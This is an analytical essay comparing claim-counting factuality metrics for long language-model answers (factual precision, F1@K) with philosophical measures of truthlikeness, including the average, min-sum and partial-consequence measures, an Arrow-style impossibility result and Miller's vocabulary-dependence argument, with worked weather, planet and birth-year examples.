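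Precision also has a philosophical counterpart of its own. Cevolani and Schurz (2017), in *Probability, approximate truth, and truthlikeness*, distinguish truthlikeness from approximate truth, which is closeness to being true, regardless of how much the statement leaves out. In the definition that Vignero and Wenmackers restate, approximate truth is a theory's true content divided by its total content:

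approximate truth = true content / (true content + false content)

Each basic claim has content 1/n, whether it is true or false, so for a list of basic claims this ratio becomes (S/n) / (S/n + F/n), which equals S / T, or factual precision. Developers who report precision are therefore measuring a quantity that philosophers have also defined, but it isn't truthlikeness. Both ratios are undefined (0/0) for an answer with no claims.

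The two measures give different scores when an answer contains claims that are not basic. Suppose a forecaster predicts "it is cold, and it is rainy or windy". An extractor would probably list two claims, the first false and the second true, for a precision of 0.5. Cevolani and Schurz's definition gives "rainy or windy" a third of the content of "it is cold", because it is less specific, so the forecast's approximate truth is 0.25.

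We can now rank answer A (4 true claims) and answer B (14 true and 2 false) from the example with 20 questions.

| | Share of questions addressed | Precision | Contrast, φ = 1 | Contrast, φ = 5 | Contrast, φ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Answer B | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

B has ten more truths than A and two more falsehoods, so the two answers tie when one falsehood counts as much as five truths (φ = 5). B is closer to the truth when φ is lower than that, and A is closer when it is higher. At φ = 7, B is no better than saying nothing, and above 7 it is worse. For most purposes, five truths seems a heavy weight to give one error, so B is usually the better approximation, though someone checking drug doses could reasonably disagree.

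Logic cannot settle the value of φ. Cevolani and colleagues also give a comparative version of their definition, without numbers, on which one answer beats another only if it has more of the true claims and no additional false ones, or fewer of the false claims and all of the other answer's true ones. That version cannot rank A against B, even if all of A's claims are among B's true ones. Ranking them requires a weight for errors relative to truths, and any numerical score includes one, whether or not its developers chose it.

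### The penalty weight hidden in F1@K

Current work still uses F1@K in its original form. For example, *FactCorrector* (2026), which describes a method for correcting long answers, defines precision, recall and F1@K as the earlier programs did. For an answer with at most K true claims, the score is 2S / (S + F + K), which rises with every additional truth and, once the answer contains at least one truth, falls with every additional error. The score therefore mostly agrees with the comparative definition. If K equals the number of basic questions, the recall term is a true recall, the share of questions that the answer gets right.

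There are two exceptions. Once an error-free answer has K true claims, its F1@K score is 1 and further true claims don't raise it. An answer with no true claims scores 0, however many errors it contains. With 20 questions and φ = 1, the contrast measure instead gives silence 0, one falsehood −0.05 and ten falsehoods −0.5. The difference could matter in training, because a model with no information about a subject scores no lower under F1@K for making up ten claims than for staying silent, and scores higher if one happens to be true.

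F1@K also has an implicit penalty weight. Suppose an answer gains one more false claim. How many more true claims does it need to get back to its previous score? Under the contrast measure the number is always φ. Under the other two scores it depends on the answer:

| Score | True claims needed per additional error | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast measure | φ | φ | φ |
| Factual precision | S / F | no number is enough | 7 |
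| F1@20 | S / (F + K) | 0.2 | 0.64 |

Precision penalizes a new error very heavily when an answer contains few errors. A could never make up for a first mistake, and B would need seven more truths to make up for a third, which is more than its unanswered questions could supply. F1@K penalizes errors more lightly. As long as S is no larger than K, S / (F + K) cannot exceed 1, so one additional truth is always enough to offset an additional error. In that range, a developer cannot use F1@K to treat a false claim as worse than a missing one.

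Above K, F1@K switches to the same exchange rate as precision, S / F true claims for each false one. Because Song and colleagues set K to the median, at least half of the answers they compare fall in the lenient range. Some of the longer ones fall in the strict range, where offsetting the same mistake can take several times as many true claims. Nothing in the theory of truthlikeness supports a penalty that changes in this way. The contrast measure also has an arbitrary parameter, but it is a single, explicit number.

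### Four conditions

Counting claims is a sound measure of truthlikeness if the claims are basic and independent, the answers being compared are scored on the same list of questions, the evaluator states the weights, and the verdicts are reliable. Real evaluations vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

A shared list of questions is the hardest to obtain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which describes a training method for long answers, justifies using K by arguing that nobody can feasibly define the complete set of expected facts for open-ended writing. That is probably right, but for some purposes nobody needs to write the list out. If several models answer the same prompt, n is the same for all of them, so S − φF ranks their answers without anyone knowing n. The value of n matters for averages across prompts, because a surplus of 5 truths covers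 half of a subject with 10 questions but a twentieth of a subject with 100.

Even an unwritten list of claims has to exclude some true statements. Otherwise, a model can pad its answer with trivial or irrelevant ones, and S no longer measures progress on the user's question.

The weights include φ and the importance of each question. The contrast measure gives every question an equal weight of 1/n, but because it is additive, an evaluator can use unequal weights that add up to 1, which can change a ranking. Suppose that one of the 20 questions carries half of the total weight, that B gets it wrong, and that A doesn't address it. With φ = 1, B's score then falls from 0.6 to −0.16 and A's falls from 0.2 to 0.11, so A is closer to the truth. Equal weights are also a choice, and may be a poor one when a single claim could hurt someone.

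An evaluator who punishes errors more severely, by raising φ, needs a more accurate checker. When a checker accepts a false claim as true, the answer avoids a penalty of φ/n and gains a credit of 1/n, so a single wrong verdict changes the score by (1 + φ)/n. For an answer to 20 questions, the change is 0.1 with φ = 1 and 0.3 with φ = 5.

The treatment of unsettled claims can matter even more. If all the claims in Song and colleagues' labelled sample (176 supported, 9 contradicted, 135 inconclusive) came from one answer, its surplus with φ = 1 would be 167 if inconclusive claims were ignored, but only 32 if they counted as false. With φ = 2, the figures would be 158 and −112. The negative score ranks the answer below silence, mainly because of claims that may well be true. This problem is less visible with precision, which is never negative, but a contrast measure needs separate categories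 for "false" and "not settled".

Programs also differ in how they treat conflicting evidence. FactCorrector defines a claim as supported if at least one passage clearly supports it. Song and colleagues also require that no search result contradict it. The difference affected few claims in their sample, where conflicting results made only 7 of the 320 inconclusive, but it would affect more claims on disputed subjects.

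The remaining condition is that the claims be basic and independent. Cevolani considers this a reasonable assumption for a history book that makes many separate assertions about particular events, or for a laboratory's database of experimental results. Biographies come close to meeting the condition, but SAFE's four overlapping claims about Longwood House clearly don't meet it. SAFE gave four credits for a single assertion, though it would have given only one for a date of birth.

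Counting correct claims can also mislead when the claims are numerical. Vignero and Wenmackers give an example with three outcomes whose true probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. One theory assigns them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and another assigns them 0.18, 0.51 and 0.31. The first gets one value exactly right and the second gets none, so a count of correct values favours the first, although the second is closer to the truth. Counting works for yes-or-no questions, but when answers can be nearly right, a score has to measure how far they are from the true values.

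### Claims that leave alternatives open

Many careful answers contain either-or claims, such as "the delay was due to illness or a shortage of money". The contrast measure gives these no credit because they imply no basic claim. In the weather model, "it is hot or rainy" scores 0, the same as a tautology, although both alternatives are true. "It is cold or dry or still" also scores 0, although it is false and excludes only the actual world. Factual precision has the opposite fault, because it gives a true either-or claim as much credit as a true definite one.

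Cevolani and Festa (2018), in *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, fix this by letting a statement imply a basic claim to a degree. At the start, all eight worlds count as equally probable, so "it is hot" has a probability of 1/2. "It is hot or rainy" excludes the two worlds that are cold and dry. Of the remaining six, four are hot, so the probability of "it is hot" rises to 2/3. The amount of information that a statement gives about a basic claim is twice the change in probability:

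2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/3

A statement that implies the basic claim gets 1 on this scale, and a statement with no bearing on it gets 0. "It is hot or rainy" also gives 1/3 for "it is rainy" and 0 for "it is windy". To calculate truthlikeness, add up the information about every true basic claim whose probability has risen, subtract the information about every false one whose probability has risen, and divide by the number of questions. Here that gives (1/3 + 1/3) / 3, or about 0.22. (In Cevolani and Festa's own example the weather is actually cold, so their statement is "cold or rainy".)

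For lists of basic claims, the new measure gives the same scores as the contrast measure with φ = 1. For other statements, it differs both from the contrast measure and from Schurz and Weingartner's measure, which gives reduced credit to relevant elements containing "or". The table shows all of them for the weather model, with Schurz and Weingartner's figures divided by the number of questions to put them on the same scale:

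| Statement | True? | Precision | Contrast measure | Relevant elements | Partial consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | yes | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| hot or rainy | yes | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| hot or dry | yes | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| hot or dry or windy | yes | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| cold or dry or still | no | 0 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| cold | no | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The choice matters more in larger domains. Suppose answer C to the prompt with 20 questions consists of ten either-or claims, each covering two different questions, and all the alternatives are true. Its precision and its F1@K with K = 10 are both 1. The contrast measure gives it 0, and Schurz and Weingartner's measure gives it 0.025. The partial-consequence measure gives it 0.33, which is between answer A's 0.2 for four definite truths and answer B's 0.6.

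The last figure is so low because their discount depends on the size of the domain. A true claim with two true alternatives is worth a third of a definite claim when there are 3 questions, but only a twentieth when there are 20. They designed the discount so that a true claim would outweigh all the either-or statements that pair it with another basic claim, taken together. That makes sense for comparing theories by their logical strength, but less so for a reader, who learns just as much about illness and money however many other questions the subject raises. Cevolani and Festa's measure keeps the value at two thirds of a definite claim.

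The drawback of their measure is that, unlike Schurz and Weingartner's, it violates the principle that more informative truths are closer to the whole truth. In the table, "it is hot or dry" scores 0 and "it is hot or dry or windy" scores 0.05, although both are true and the first is more informative. The shorter statement favours one truth and one falsehood equally, and they cancel out. The longer one also slightly favours the truth that it is windy. The violation affects only statements with "or" in them.

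Cevolani and Festa had not expected this result, since they started from a measure that respects the principle. They traced it to a theorem that their measure equals twice the average measure minus 1. The average measure is the mean closeness to the actual world of all the worlds that a statement allows. Pavel Tichý and Graham Oddie had developed the average measure from the likeness approach, without counting consequences.

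## How can a false answer be scored by its distance from the truth?

The likeness approach scores a statement by how far the worlds it allows are from the actual one. Pavel Tichý and Risto Hilpinen developed it independently in the mid-1970s, after Popper's definition had failed. The approach first measures the distance between any two worlds, then turns the distances of all the worlds a statement allows into a single distance for the statement. The second step, known as the extension problem, has caused most of the disagreement.

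### Distances between worlds

In the weather model, the distance between two worlds is the number of basic questions on which they differ. We can picture the eight worlds as the corners of a cube, where the distance between two corners is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. For a quantity, the distance is the difference between the two numbers. The solar system has 8 planets, so a world with 9 is at distance 1 from the truth and a world with 20 is at distance 12.

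A complete forecast allows only one world, so its score is that world's distance from the actual world. "It is cold" allows four worlds. If the weather is actually hot, rainy and windy, their distances from the actual world are 1, 2, 2 and 3, and scoring the forecast takes a second step, which is to choose a way to combine those distances.

### Nearest and farthest, average, and min-sum

The table gives the figures that the main rules use, calculated from the distances. A lower number means closer to the truth.

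| Statement | True? | Nearest world | Farthest world | Average | Sum | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy and windy | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hot and rainy | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| hot | yes | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| hot or dry or windy | yes | 0 | 3 | 1.43 | 10 | 5 |
| hot or dry | yes | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| hot or not hot | yes | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 12 | 6 |
| cold, rainy and windy | no | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
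| cold | no | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4.5 |
| cold and dry | no | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| cold, dry and still | no | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Hilpinen's rule uses only the nearest and farthest worlds a statement allows. One statement is closer to the truth than another if it does at least as well on both and better on at least one. This ranks "cold, rainy and windy" above "cold", and "cold" above "cold, dry and still", so adding mistakes to a false statement doesn't improve it. But every true statement allows the actual world, at distance 0, and no false statement does. So the rule never ranks a false statement above a true one, even a tautology, which was also a defect of Popper's definition.

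In 1977 Ilkka Niiniluoto suggested averaging the two numbers, which removes this defect. "Cold, rainy and windy" then scores 1 and the tautology 1.5. But the worlds in between still don't affect the score. For example, "at least two of hot, rainy and windy hold, or none does" and "at most one of them holds, or all do" are both true. Each has its nearest world at 0 and its farthest at 3, so both score 1.5. Yet most of the worlds that the first statement allows are close to the actual one, while most of those that the second allows are far from it.

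Tichý and Graham Oddie average the distances of the allowed worlds, which gives those two statements 1.2 and 1.8. The average measure also lets a good falsehood score better than a poor truth, and it makes "cold" worse with each added mistake. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists averages of 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold", but the distances give 1 and 2.) Like the partial-consequence measure, it has the awkward result that "hot or dry" is further from the truth than the less informative "hot or dry or windy". Their averages are 1.5 and 1.43. The shorter statement excludes one more world, "cold, rainy and windy", which is only one step from the truth, and excluding a world that is closer than average makes the average worse.

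Niiniluoto's later proposal, the min-sum measure, combines the distance of the nearest world with the sum of all the distances. Each additional world a statement allows increases the sum, and distant worlds increase it most, so the measure penalizes vagueness. Among true statements, the more informative one is always closer to the truth, as Popper wanted. The table uses the simplest version, half of the nearest distance plus half of the sum. "Cold, dry and still" scores 3, "cold and dry" 3.5 and "cold" 4.5, so a forecast that is wrong about everything counts as closer to the truth than one that makes only two of the same mistakes.

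This result depends on the weights. Niiniluoto's full measure puts both parts on a common scale and lets the user weight them. If we divide each part by its largest possible value (3 for the nearest distance and 12 for the sum) and weight them equally, the scores become 0.63 for "cold, dry and still", 0.54 for "cold and dry" and 0.5 for "cold". The awkward ranking of the first two returns only if the sum has more than twice the weight of the nearest distance.

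Min-sum also has an odd result that reweighting cannot remove. "Cold, rainy and windy" and "hot, dry and windy" are each one step from the truth. A statement that one or the other is the case allows only those two worlds, but min-sum places it further from the truth than either, because it adds up the distances of both. Niiniluoto accepts results like this. In correspondence that Cevolani and Festa report in *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, he considered weakening "cold" to "cold or still", which is also false. In his view this doesn't improve our best guess about the weather, since the nearest world it allows is no closer to the truth, and it gives us less information. The average measure counts the weaker statement as closer, at 1.83 against 2, because it commits the speaker less firmly to something false.

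### Does more content always help a true statement?

Philosophers who want the truthlikeness of true statements to increase with their content have a reason to prefer min-sum. Oddie rejects this principle, and the planet example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports him. It starts with a series of false answers about the number of planets, which narrow from "10 to 20" to "exactly 20". Adding "or 8" to each answer gives a second series, which is true throughout, and adding "or 9" instead gives a third, which is still false. The encyclopedia suggests that all three series get steadily worse as the range narrows.

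We can check this against the average measure. The table gives the average distance from 8 for some steps in each series:

| Range | Range alone | "8, or" the range | "9, or" the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| 14 to 20 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 17 to 20 | 10.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| 19 to 20 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| exactly 20 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

As the encyclopedia says, the last two columns behave alike, but neither gets steadily worse. Both get worse until the range has shrunk to a few numbers and then improve, because the good candidate makes up a growing share of what is left. "8 or 20" is the best statement in its series. So even the measure that this argument is meant to support conflicts with the intuition behind it. The two series also behave alike on min-sum, where both improve at every step.

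The example still shows that someone can narrow down a true statement by excluding fairly good possibilities and keeping bad ones. Whether that counts as progress depends on how the reader uses the statement. A reader who picks one of the remaining numbers at random would be further off, on average, with "8, or 17 to 20" than with "8, or 10 to 20", but a reader who can check each number would prefer the first list because it is shorter.

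The two sides sometimes agree even about statements with "or" in them. On the average measure, "hot" is closer to the truth than "hot or rainy", which is closer than "hot or rainy or windy". Cevolani and Festa show that when all the alternatives in such a statement are true, more content always brings it closer to the truth.

### Why counting and averaging agree

Cevolani and Festa proved that the partial-consequence measure equals twice the average measure minus 1. The average measure here measures closeness to the truth, from 0 for a forecast that is wrong about everything to 1 for the whole truth.

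The proof swaps the order in which we add things up. The closeness of one world is the share of true basic claims that hold in it. To average this over the allowed worlds, we can go through the worlds one at a time and count the true claims in each. Or we can go through the true claims one at a time, and find the share of allowed worlds in which each holds. The total is the same. "Hot or rainy" allows six worlds, of which four are hot, four are rainy and three are windy, so its average closeness is

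(4/6 + 4/6 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.61

Twice this figure minus 1 is 0.22, the score that the partial-consequence measure gave it.

For a list of basic claims, the result is simpler still. Suppose an answer makes S true claims and F false ones about n questions. Every allowed world is right on S questions and wrong on F, and the open questions come out right in half of the worlds. The average distance is therefore

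F + (n − S − F) / 2

and twice the corresponding closeness minus 1 is (S − F) / n, which is the contrast measure with φ = 1. Someone who counts true and false basic claims is also ranking answers by average distance from the truth, without having to list any worlds.

By this measure, answer B (14 true claims and 2 false) is closer to the truth than answer A (4 true claims out of 20), because the worlds B allows are at an average distance of 4 and those A allows are at an average distance of 8. Hilpinen's rule cannot rank the two, since A's nearest world is closer to the truth than B's, but its farthest world is farther away. Min-sum with equal weights on the common scale favours A, which scores 0.025 to B's 0.05 (lower is closer). A's four claims exclude most of the worlds, so under min-sum B gains little from saying more and loses more for its two mistakes.

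The theorem covers only φ = 1, but a weighted average can reproduce other values. Suppose readers believe every claim in an answer and guess the questions it leaves open, getting each one right with probability q. They end up right on S + q(n − S − F) questions on average. Ranking answers by this number gives the same order as the contrast measure with

φ = q / (1 − q)

This follows from the two formulas. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions gives φ = 1. At φ = 5, where A and B tie, readers would guess right five times out of six without help. A heavy penalty for errors therefore makes sense for readers who already know the subject well, because a false claim is likely to replace a correct belief.

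### Can one measure satisfy both content and likeness?

Min-sum mixes content with likeness. *An impossibility theorem for verisimilitude* (Zwart and Franssen, 2007) proved that, under certain conditions, no mixture of the two can be fair to both. The proof adapts a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, with content and likeness as the two voters and statements as the candidates.

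By their definitions, statement A has at least as much truth content as statement B if B allows every world that A allows, except perhaps the actual one. A is at least as truthlike as B if, for each of B's best worlds, A allows one at least as close to the actual world, and if each of A's worst worlds is at least as close to it as some world that B allows.

A procedure for combining the orders takes the two rankings of any set of statements and returns a single consistent ranking. It uses no other information, so it must treat any two pairs of statements alike if both orders rank them in the same way. Zwart and Franssen set three further requirements:

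- **Unanimity:** if both orders rank A strictly above B, so does the combined ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the combined ranking of A and B depends only on how the two orders rank A and B, whatever other statements are under consideration.
- **Non-dictatorship:** neither order always gets its way when it ranks one statement strictly above another.

No procedure meets all three if the language has at least two independent basic claims. Arrow's proof doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that voters can hold any combination of rankings, and some combinations of content and likeness rankings cannot occur. Zwart and Franssen therefore worked through all 27 possible rules for handling two statements on which the orders don't fully agree.

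Three statements from the weather model show why the obvious compromise fails:

| Statement | Worlds allowed | Content order | Likeness order |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold, dry and still | 1 | first | third |
| cold and dry, or else hot, rainy and windy | 3 | second | first |
| cold | 4 | third | second |

A procedure that declares a tie whenever the orders conflict would violate unanimity. The orders conflict over how "cold, dry and still" compares with each of the other two statements, so all three would have to tie. But both orders rank the either-or statement above "cold", and unanimity requires the combined ranking to do the same. A procedure that follows either the content order or the likeness order in one such conflict has to follow the same order in every such conflict, because it has no information that could distinguish them.

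Zwart and Franssen suggest that the context should decide which order takes priority, and they don't conclude that all mixtures are useless. If a classroom contains 21 students, all female, then "20 students" is closer to the truth than "19 students", but "19 students, all female" may be better than "20 students, all male". They also state, without giving the proof, that the same restriction applies to min-sum, so content dictates its verdicts whenever they depend only on the two rankings. Niiniluoto had already agreed that his theory can produce either a content ordering or a likeness ordering.

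The main objection, made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches*, is that the definitions exclude the leading example on each side, Popper's original account from the content approach and the average measure from the likeness approach. Zwart and Franssen had listed Tichý and Oddie's average measure among the likeness definitions, but a simple case supports the encyclopedia. Suppose one statement says that an odd number of hot, rainy and windy hold, and another says that an even number do. The likeness order ranks the odd statement higher because its nearest and farthest worlds are at distances 0 and 2 from the truth, against 1 and 3 for the even one. On the average measure, the two statements tie at 1.5.

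Schurz and Weingartner (2010) reply that the theorem applies only to accounts based on possible worlds, where a theory is a set of alternative worlds. It does not apply to their consequence approach, where a theory is a conjunction of parts. Measured by worlds, "cold and dry" has more content than "cold" but is less like the truth. If we measure by parts instead, it has one more false part and no more true ones, so it is worse on both content and likeness. They argue that representing theories by their parts is closer to what Popper meant by content and removes the conflict. Claim-counting programs also divide an answer into parts, so the theorem is not much of a problem for them when the answer is a plain list of basic claims.

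Oddie, in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, returned in 2013 to the question of whether the approaches can be combined. Oddie proposed three principles for extending distances from worlds to statements:

- If all the allowed worlds are at the same distance, the statement is at that distance too.
- Replacing an allowed world with one at least as close never takes the statement further from the truth.
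- The effect of such a replacement depends on nothing except the distances of the two worlds and the number of worlds allowed.

Averaging is the only rule that satisfies all three conditions. Min-sum violates the first, as the example of two equally distant forecasts showed. Averaging only the nearest and farthest worlds violates the third, because replacing a world in the middle changes nothing, while replacing an extreme one can change the result.

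These principles are compatible with truthlikeness increasing with content among truths only if no falsehood is ever closer to the truth than any truth. One way to meet this condition is to treat every world except the actual one as equally far away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore presents a choice between giving up the third principle and giving up the principle about content. The third principle looks like the weaker of the two, since it rules out by definition any special credit for the nearest world, which Niiniluoto's "best guess" argument relies on.

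### A birth year wrong by 1 or by 100

Within each claim, a yes-or-no checker treats all wrong worlds as equally far from the truth. If someone was born in 1900, the claims "born in 1901" and "born in 2000" are both unsupported, and each lowers factual precision by the same amount.

The average measure separates them. If the only possible years are 1800 to 2000 and all count equally, the distances in years are:

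| Claim | True? | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| born in 1900 | yes | 0 |
| born between 1899 and 1901 | yes | 0.7 |
| born in 1901 | no | 1 |
| born between 1890 and 1910 | yes | 5.2 |
| no claim about the year | – | 50.2 |
| born in 2000 | no | 100 |

Here a near miss scores much better than silence and a wild error much worse, with the break-even point at an error of about 50 years. The contrast measure with yes-or-no verdicts scores both false years below silence, and precision gives the two true ranges the same credit as the exact year. Training on such verdicts would not favor 1901 over 2000 when the model cannot find the right year, and the model could avoid the risk of error by giving a range, however wide.

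To combine years with other claims, an evaluator needs a common scale. Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, gives each quantitative claim a value between 0 and 1:

value = 1 − min(1, error / scale)

The scale is the size of error at which a claim loses all credit. For some quantities, such as mass, the measured value itself can serve as the scale. This doesn't work for calendar years, because their zero point is arbitrary. Dividing by 1900 would give "born in 2000" a value of 0.95. The evaluator has to choose a number of years instead, and the choice matters:

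| Claimed year | Yes-or-no verdict | Scale of 10 years | Scale of 50 years | Scale of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| 1910 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 2000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Romero requires the scale to have some justification apart from the scores it produces, and recommends keeping the raw errors because the scores don't distinguish between errors beyond the cut-off.

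The value of a set of claims is the mean of their values, weighted by relevance if necessary. The claims should be averaged all at once, because averaging them in pairs, as an earlier version of the theory did, makes the result depend on the order. Three claims with values 1, 0.5 and 0 have a mean of 0.5, but averaging in pairs could give 0.375 or 0.625, depending on which two the evaluator combined first.

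Suppose that both false claims in answer B are birth years. With a scale of 50 years, the mean over B's 16 claims is 0.998 if each date is off by 1 year and 0.875 if each is off by 100, while factual precision is 0.875 in both cases. But like precision, Romero's mean covers only the claims in an answer, so an answer with a single exact claim scores 1. The mean measures accuracy, not how much of the whole truth an answer covers, a distinction Romero also draws.

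The shape of the penalty can change rankings too. Suppose one biography gives the right birth year and a death year that is off by 10, and another gets both years wrong by 6. With a scale of 10 years, Romero's formula gives them 0.5 and 0.4. If we square the scaled error before subtracting it, the scores become 0.5 and 0.64, and the second biography ranks higher. Romero regards the straight-line penalty as a modelling assumption and advises checking whether a comparison holds under other reasonable choices. A yes-or-no verdict also assumes a penalty shape, one that jumps to its maximum at the smallest error.

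Graded scores also depend more heavily on the reference value. In Romero's example, the true value is 100, a faulty instrument gives a reference value of 110, and the scale is 100. A claim of 110 then gets full marks, and the correct claim of 100 gets 0.9. An incorrect date in a reference source would have the same effect.

### When the claim or the truth is a probability

Cevolani and Festa (2021), in *Approaching deterministic and probabilistic truth*, extend the average measure to claims that state probabilities. For each basic question, they take the gap between the probability that a theory assigns to the true answer and that answer's actual probability. They subtract this gap from 1, then average the results over all the questions. If Adam puts the chance of rain at 80%, Eve puts it at 30%, and it rains, Adam's closeness is 0.8 and Eve's is 0.3. The formula also covers definite claims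 when the truth is a probability. If Adam says that it will rain and Eve says that it won't, in a place where it rains on 90% of days, their scores are 0.9 and 0.1.

The same formula works for an ordinary statement once we turn the statement into probabilities by counting the worlds it allows, as we did for "hot or rainy". The average measure is therefore the special case in which the truth is certain.

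Cevolani and Festa add an optional discount for forecasts on the wrong side of 50%. Forecasts of 90% and 60% are as far apart as forecasts of 65% and 35%, but only the second pair differ on whether rain is likely. With a discount of one half, Eve's score falls from 0.3 to 0.15. With the full discount, similar forecasts can get very different scores. When it rains, a forecast of 51% scores 0.51 but one of 49% scores 0.

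The undiscounted formula also ranks the two theories correctly in Vignero and Wenmackers's three-outcome example, where counting exact matches puts the worse theory first. The theory with one exact value and two large errors scores 0.73, and the theory that is slightly wrong about all three values scores 0.99.

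## Does the score depend on how an answer is divided into claims?

Counting true claims and averaging distances both start from a list of basic questions. The weather model used "hot, rainy, windy" without defending that choice. David Miller, one of the two philosophers who refuted Popper's definition, argued that other lists describe the same weather equally well and can reverse the ranking of the same forecasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the most powerful and influential argument against the likeness approach, and lists the same problem among the main ones for the consequence approach. Claim-counting scores face it too, because a program has to divide an answer into claims before it can count them.

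### The same weather in other words

The argument introduces two new words. The weather is "minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the new vocabulary describes the same eight worlds as the old one. Suppose again that it is in fact hot, rainy and windy:

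| Forecast | Errors | The same forecast in the new vocabulary | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy and windy (the truth) | 0 | hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| cold, rainy and windy | 1 | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| cold, dry and windy | 2 | cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry and still | 3 | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The best and worst of the three false forecasts change places. The factual precision of "cold, rainy and windy" falls from 0.67 to 0, and its score on the contrast measure with φ = 1 falls from 0.33 to −1.

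Logic gives no reason to prefer the ordinary vocabulary to the new one, or the reverse, because each can be defined from the other in the same way. "Minnesotan" seems like a trick because its definition combines two ordinary conditions, but someone who grew up with the new vocabulary could make the same complaint about "rainy", which they would have to define as "both hot and minnesotan, or neither".

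The new claims also pass the logical tests for a good list of claims. They are independent of each other, and a reader could reconstruct the whole forecast from them. The list considered earlier ("it is hot or dry", "it is rainy or still", "it is windy or cold") fails the second test because it allows both a hot, rainy, windy world and a cold, dry, still one.

The same reversal is possible for any two false forecasts that answer every question but differ in their number of errors. We can swap the labels of the two worlds they describe, leave the other labels alone, and define new basic terms to match. Every combination of the new terms still describes exactly one world, and the two forecasts have exchanged scores. Most terms produced this way would be useless in conversation, but they are logically acceptable.

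Some judgements stay the same in every vocabulary. A true statement remains true, and the whole truth always gets the highest score. Popper's definition and the symmetric difference are also unaffected, because they depend only on which worlds a statement allows. However, these two measures cannot distinguish a forecast with one mistake from a forecast with three. A measure that does so needs information beyond logic and truth values, which the choice of basic questions provides.

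### A birth, a death and an age

The problem also arises with ordinary words. Suppose someone was born in 1950 and died in 2010, aged 60. One answer gives the dates 1940–2010, which makes the person 70 at death. Another gives 1940–2000, which makes the person 60. (Birthdays can shift an age by a year, which doesn't matter here.) The number of errors depends on which facts the evaluator counts:

| Facts counted | Errors in 1940–2010 | Errors in 1940–2000 |
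|---|---|---|
| birth and death | 1 | 2 |
| birth and age | 2 | 1 |
| death and age | 1 | 1 |
| all three | 2 | 2 |

Any two of these facts determine the third, so every row covers the same information. Counting all three isn't neutral either, because the claims overlap and a consistent answer can't get exactly one wrong. If it gets two right, it must get the third right too.

If near misses get partial credit, the ranking still depends on how the answer is divided into claims. When the claims are the birth and death years, the errors add up to 10 years for 1940–2010 and 20 years for 1940–2000. When the claims are the birth year and the age at death, the errors add up to 20 years and 10 years. If a claim loses credit in proportion to its error, with none left at 50 years, and the score is the average over the claims, then 1940–2010 scores 0.9 and 1940–2000 scores 0.8 with the first pair of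 claims. With the second pair, the scores are 0.8 and 0.9.

In a claim-counting program, the wording of an answer often determines how it is divided into claims. Suppose a model gets a person's birth year wrong but their death year right. If it writes "born in 1940, died in 2010", the extractor will probably list two claims, one of them true, for a factual precision of 0.5. If it writes "born in 1940, lived to the age of 70", both claims are false and the factual precision is 0, even though the two sentences give a reader the same information.

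Miller (1975), in *The accuracy of predictions*, applied the argument to numerical theories. Eyre (2023), in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, regards the result as a paradox because scientists routinely judge one prediction closer to the observations than another. Eyre looks for a solution in the errors that affect both observations and predictions.

The example with the dates suggests how such a solution could work. Let b, d and a be an answer's errors in birth year, death year and age, so that d = b + a. Suppose that historians' mistakes about births and deaths are independent and equally large. A natural squared distance is then

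b² + d² = b² + (b + a)²

The right-hand side uses only birth and age but gives the same results, 100 for 1940–2010 and 200 for 1940–2000, so changing the vocabulary no longer changes the ranking. But suppose the historians had worked from a birth register and from gravestones that give only an age. Then the independent errors would be b and a, the distance would be b² + a², and the ranking would reverse. The choice of distance is now a factual question about where errors come from, which is progress, but for most claims in a chatbot's answer nobody knows enough to settle it.

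Barnes, in *The language dependence of accuracy*, accepts Miller's conclusion and compares false quantitative theories by their status as knowledge instead of their accuracy. That status depends mainly on the soundness of the measurement procedure that produced the theories. A claim-counting score contains no information about how a model arrived at its claims, so it cannot be used for this comparison. Replacing definite claims with probabilities does not help either. *Accuracy, Language Dependence, and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (2022) applies a variant of Miller's argument to the accuracy of degrees of belief.

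### Which list is the right one?

One reply to Miller is that some properties are more natural than others. "Hot", "rainy" and "windy" would then pick out real features of the world, while "minnesotan" would be an artificial combination. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that we should use developed science to determine which properties are genuine.

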